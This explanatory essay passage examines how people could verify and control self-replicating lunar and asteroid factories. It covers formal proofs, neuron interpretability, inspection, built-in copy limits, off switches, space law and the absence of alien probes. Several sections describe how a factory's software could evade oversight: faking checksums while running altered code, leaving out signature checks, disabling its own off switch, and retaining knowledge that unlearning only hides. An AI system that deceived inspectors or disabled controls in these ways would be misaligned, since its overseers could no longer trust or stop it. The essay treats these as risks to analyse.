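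The circuit was hard to predict as well. It worked less well on a different part of the same chip, and it tolerated only a narrow range of temperatures. By 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell had explained most of its behaviour.

A replicator could not use many parts like this one. It has to build the same circuit thousands of times on chips that differ slightly, so a design that suits only one chip is useless. Thompson later produced sturdier designs by scoring circuits on several chips at different temperatures.

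In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with antennas that another genetic algorithm had designed. The program simulated the radio waves from wires bent in many different ways and kept the best shape. The chosen design looks like a mangled paper clip, and nobody can say what each bend is for. But the equations of electromagnetism apply to a wire of any shape, so engineers could calculate the antenna's performance and then measure it in a test chamber.

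Some radio chips now have equally strange layouts. In 2024 a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton University trained a neural network to estimate how almost any pattern of metal on a chip would carry high-frequency signals, and a search program used these estimates to find good patterns. The patterns look random, and Sengupta said that people cannot really understand them, although the patterns can outperform conventional layouts. The software also proposed some that did not work, so engineers still had to check the designs by simulation and by measuring finished chips.

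Antennas and radio chips are easy to check because each does one job, but a factory's control software is harder because it does thousands. Even 50 on-off sensors can produce 2⁵⁰ combinations of readings, and testing the software on all of them at a million per second would take about 36 years.

A proof can cover every case at once, even if nobody understands it. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle the old question of whether anyone can colour the whole numbers red and blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. It is possible up to 7,824 but no further. The proof takes up 200 terabytes, which is too long for anyone to read. A much simpler program checked every step, so mathematicians only have to trust the checker. They can check proofs found by AI in the same way.

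Engineers can use this method on software too. In 2009 an Australian team proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years for only about 8,700 lines of code. AI could greatly reduce that work, but a proof covers only the statement written down. Engineers might prove that a program always orders the diggers to stop when it receives a valid signal, but not that the relay will still work after ten years in lunar dust. Nobody has a mathematical definition of "safe for humanity" to prove.

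### Whether neural networks are becoming readable

A factory's software would probably include neural networks, which programmers train on examples instead of writing line by line. A network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which combines incoming signals and passes on a result. Researchers who tried to interpret early networks found neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, including a famous one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network without enough neurons for every concept stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Anyone who wanted to interpret such a network would first have to separate these concepts, usually by training a second model to approximate the network.

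In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence for this. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks. The paper re-examines InceptionV1, the image model that had supplied much of that evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent are in a version with an improved architecture and the same size and training data. Cammarata attributes the earlier difficulty to design faults in the model and weak tools for studying it, and presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis.

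Research on language models suggests the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by the AI company Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and each time it adds the word "John". A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

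The main objection is that models use too many neurons for a person to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports that one model's predictions got only slightly worse when it kept just 7.8 per cent of certain neurons for each token (a word or part of a word). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same loss of accuracy and measured how many neurons 23 models needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it still needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, or roughly 290,000 per token. At one second per neuron, a person would take more than three days to follow a single token.

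A network can therefore do far too much for a person to follow, even when its individual neurons are readable. Other AI would have to do most of the reading, and people would have to trust its summary. Looking for one particular danger is easier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons help an auditor discover hidden behaviours in retrained models. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. If an owner trained a factory's software to forget how to alter its own copying limit, the software might still have that knowledge.

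### Inspecting machines from a distance

Shone and Dunlap could switch neurons off and see what changed, but an inspector on Earth would have only what the factory sent by radio. Comparing checksums would catch accidental copying errors, but not a factory that sends false reports. The factory could run altered software, keep the approved version in storage and calculate the checksum from that. The full description of NASA's factory would fit on a memory card, so a spare copy would be easy to hide.

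Machines can be programmed to cheat inspections without any advanced AI. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads with their own instruments. Inspectors of lunar factories would also need instruments that the factories had neither built nor controlled.

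Satellites could provide some of this evidence. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, notes that the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has mapped the Moon to a resolution of half a metre. At that resolution, NASA's 120-metre factory would be 240 pixels wide, and its waste heat would also be hard to hide. People could therefore count the factories on the Moon. The asteroid belt is harder to watch from Earth, because a 2-megawatt solar array there would be about 300 metres across, some 200 times too small for the Hubble telescope to show as more than a dot. Even a perfect picture of a factory would not show what its software will do next.

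Inspectors, or robots they trust, could also visit. If a share p of the factories has a fault and inspectors visit n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty factory is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

About 300 random visits give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 1 per cent of factories, whether there are ten thousand factories or a million. But random visits are a very poor way to find the first runaway. If only one of a million factories is faulty, inspectors would have to visit 950,000 of them for the same chance.

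### Limits built into the machines

Engineers could instead build in limits that work even if nobody understands the software.

| Limit | How it stops copying | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Imported parts | a copy doesn't work without chips from Earth | stockpiles; the factory's own chip plant |
| Instructions from Earth | each copy needs a file or permission | stored files; software that designs a substitute |
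| Fixed copy counts | a line of machines stops after a set number | a faulty counter; software that resets it |
| Locked designs | factories build only what engineers approved | machinery rebuilt without the lock |

Imported parts are the most convincing limit, because the factory can't make them itself. But if each copy needs only a small amount, the parts are easy to stockpile. A factory that needs one kilogram of chips per copy could store a tonne, enough for about ten more doublings. Existing factories would also keep running after the last shipment. If machines last ten years on average, half would still be working seven years later, and robots could salvage chips from the rest.

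The other limits need something to enforce them. For example, Earth could authorize each new copy with a digital signature that the factory could not forge. But some part of the factory has to check the signature and block construction without it, and a factory that redesigns itself can leave that part out. The safest place for the check is inside an imported chip that the machinery cannot run without. Growing closure therefore weakens all four limits, because a factory that makes its own chips can leave out the check.

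One broken counter can defeat a copy limit, and locked designs cost the owner money. In the earlier example, faster design and testing shortened the time to produce a new version to about four and a half months. A three-month review by engineers on Earth would lengthen that to seven and a half months, so owners who skipped the review would improve their machines faster. Customers might also want to remove limits. NASA's team considered selling "mule" factories, which lack something they need to copy themselves, but expected a black market in kits to restore it.

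### Switching them off

The same team asked whether people could always switch replicators off, and called this the "unpluggability problem". A large factory looked easy to stop because it distributes power from a central plant, unlike an animal, whose cells each produce their own energy. A radio signal could cut the factory's main supply. The team worried more about machines of 100 kilograms to 10 tonnes, because a large population of them might be almost impossible to control.

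For that case, they suggested predator machines that take replicators apart. They thought a steadily growing supply of predators could control an exponentially growing population, provided that destruction is much faster than copying. The mathematics supports this if the predators arrive early. Suppose the replicators grow at a rate r, people add a predators every year, starting from none, and each predator destroys k replicators a year. The number of replicators N then changes at the rate

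dN/dt = rN − kat,

where t is the time since the first predator. The predators win only if ka is greater than r²N₀, where N₀ is the number of replicators at the start. With yearly doubling, r² is 0.48. Against 1,000 replicators, ten new predators a year are enough if each destroys about one replicator a week. Against a million, each would have to destroy one every 11 minutes.

The team's harder question was whether a machine could disable its own off switch. They concluded that it would probably need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and rebuilding its own hardware. They did not know whether these would be enough, and they reached no firm conclusion.

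That list is less reassuring than it was in 1980. A factory that repairs and copies itself must be able to inspect and rebuild its own hardware, and AI can now write programs. Omitting the switch from the factory's stored description probably wouldn't hide it, since Laing had shown that a machine can work out its own structure by inspecting itself. The team thought it nearly impossible to guarantee that an intelligent replicator would behave well, though they hoped people could teach it right from wrong.

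Designers could make a factory stop unless Earth sent it a signal every month, rather than stop when Earth sent one. The factory would then at least shut down if its owner disappeared or its antenna broke. But a fault in one transmitter on Earth could stop every factory on the Moon.

People might also be unwilling to use a working off switch. NASA's team asked whether Americans could unplug all their computers, or the Social Security Administration, which pays their pensions. If power or satellites from the Moon became just as important, shutting down the factories would itself be a disaster, and governments might put it off while the machines kept doubling in number.

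### An orphaned factory in law

In Moravec's scenario, a research division runs wild after its owner goes bankrupt. Some law already applied in the asteroid belt, because the *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), usually called the Outer Space Treaty, covers the Moon and all other celestial bodies. But according to Platt's article, as quoted in Elon University's database of predictions, the belt will have "no regulations regarding pollution, noise, or safety".

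Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision". That duty continues even if the company goes bankrupt. If an American company abandoned a factory on an asteroid, the United States would still have to supervise it, although the treaty provides no way to control a machine that ignores commands.

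If its owner went bankrupt, the factory would probably find a new one, because bankruptcy courts sell assets and a factory that doubles every year would be valuable. When the satellite phone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, its main backer, Motorola, prepared to steer the satellites into the atmosphere, but new owners bought the system for about 25 million dollars. Losing control of a factory is therefore a more serious possibility than leaving it without an owner.

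Jurisdiction over the copies is less clear. Under Article VIII, a state keeps "jurisdiction and control" over any object on its register that was "launched into outer space". That covers the seed, but nobody launched its copies. The article's ownership rule also mentions objects "constructed on a celestial body". A lawyer could argue that this brings the copies under the treaty, or that the drafters only meant structures assembled from parts sent from Earth. A copy with imported chips would at least contain some launched parts, while one made with full closure would contain none.

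Article IX requires a government to consult others before starting an activity that it has reason to believe could cause "potentially harmful interference" with them. A government that fears interference can also request consultations, but the article gives neither side a veto. Article XII is more useful for inspectors because it opens installations on the Moon to visits by other countries, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. Any country can leave the treaty one year after giving notice, which is enough time for a fast-growing population of factories to double once.

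Governments are discussing further principles for space mining, but these will not be binding. *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, a page from the UN's office for outer space, sets out a plan to finish them in 2027, after which the General Assembly might adopt them. The July 2025 version, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, would require governments to authorise private mining in advance and supervise it continuously. Miners would also have to restore the land, as far as practicable, once they finished, but a population of replicators might never finish. One country proposed that states consider creating an international body to check compliance, but the working group had not yet discussed this in detail. The principles on responsibility and interference don't distinguish between a factory that copies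 itself and any other mine.

The talks have progressed slowly since then. In April 2026 the group's chair told delegates that it was working towards consensus by 2027, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, describes a tidier draft that the group published in September, at the first of six meetings planned before April 2027. Governments have also disagreed about whether private mining is legal. NSS's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025), from an American group that promotes space settlement, describes a dispute over national laws that allow it, which some countries think break the treaty's ban on national appropriation and others defend.

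Existing law therefore makes some government answerable for a runaway seed. That gives governments a good reason to insist on an off switch before authorising a launch, but the treaty doesn't require one.

### The missing alien machines

If replicators are possible and hard to stop, some other civilisation might already have released them. In 1980 Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation would explore with probes that copy themselves at each star, because this is the cheapest method, and that the probes would fill the Galaxy within 300 million years. He concluded from their absence that no such civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that sensible civilisations would recognise the danger and prevent anyone from building such probes. Others take the absence of probes as a sign that nobody can build them.

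Ellery sides with Tipler, arguing that restraint would have to hold in every civilisation at all times, and that one exception would be enough to fill the Galaxy. He adds that humans are already developing self-replication, so if we are typical, others would have done so too. But that argument assumes our efforts will succeed.

Ellery concedes that nobody has mapped the solar system finely enough to rule out probes. Finding person-sized objects on the 10,000 or so candidate carbon-rich asteroids would require images with a resolution of 10 centimetres. In 2025 Ellery added that traces of asteroid mining by probes would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. The lack of evidence for probes therefore counts strongly against machines that consume everything they reach, but only weakly against a few that consume little.

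Even a certain absence would leave the dispute open, because it depends on two unknown numbers. Suppose N civilisations have had time to fill the Galaxy, and each has a probability p of releasing probes that would do so. The chance that none has done it is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If N is 100 and p is 10 per cent, the chance of an empty solar system is about 1 in 38,000. If N is 1 and p is still 10 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent, and if N is 0, it is 100 per cent whatever p is. Without knowing N, nobody can tell whether alien engineers failed, held back or never existed.

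The argument also concerns probes that can survive a journey between stars, which a factory on the Moon doesn't have to do. Another civilisation could have filled its own asteroid belt with factories without sending anything here. The searches Ellery cites have found no infrared waste heat from an industry surrounding a whole star, but a few million factories would be far too faint to see.
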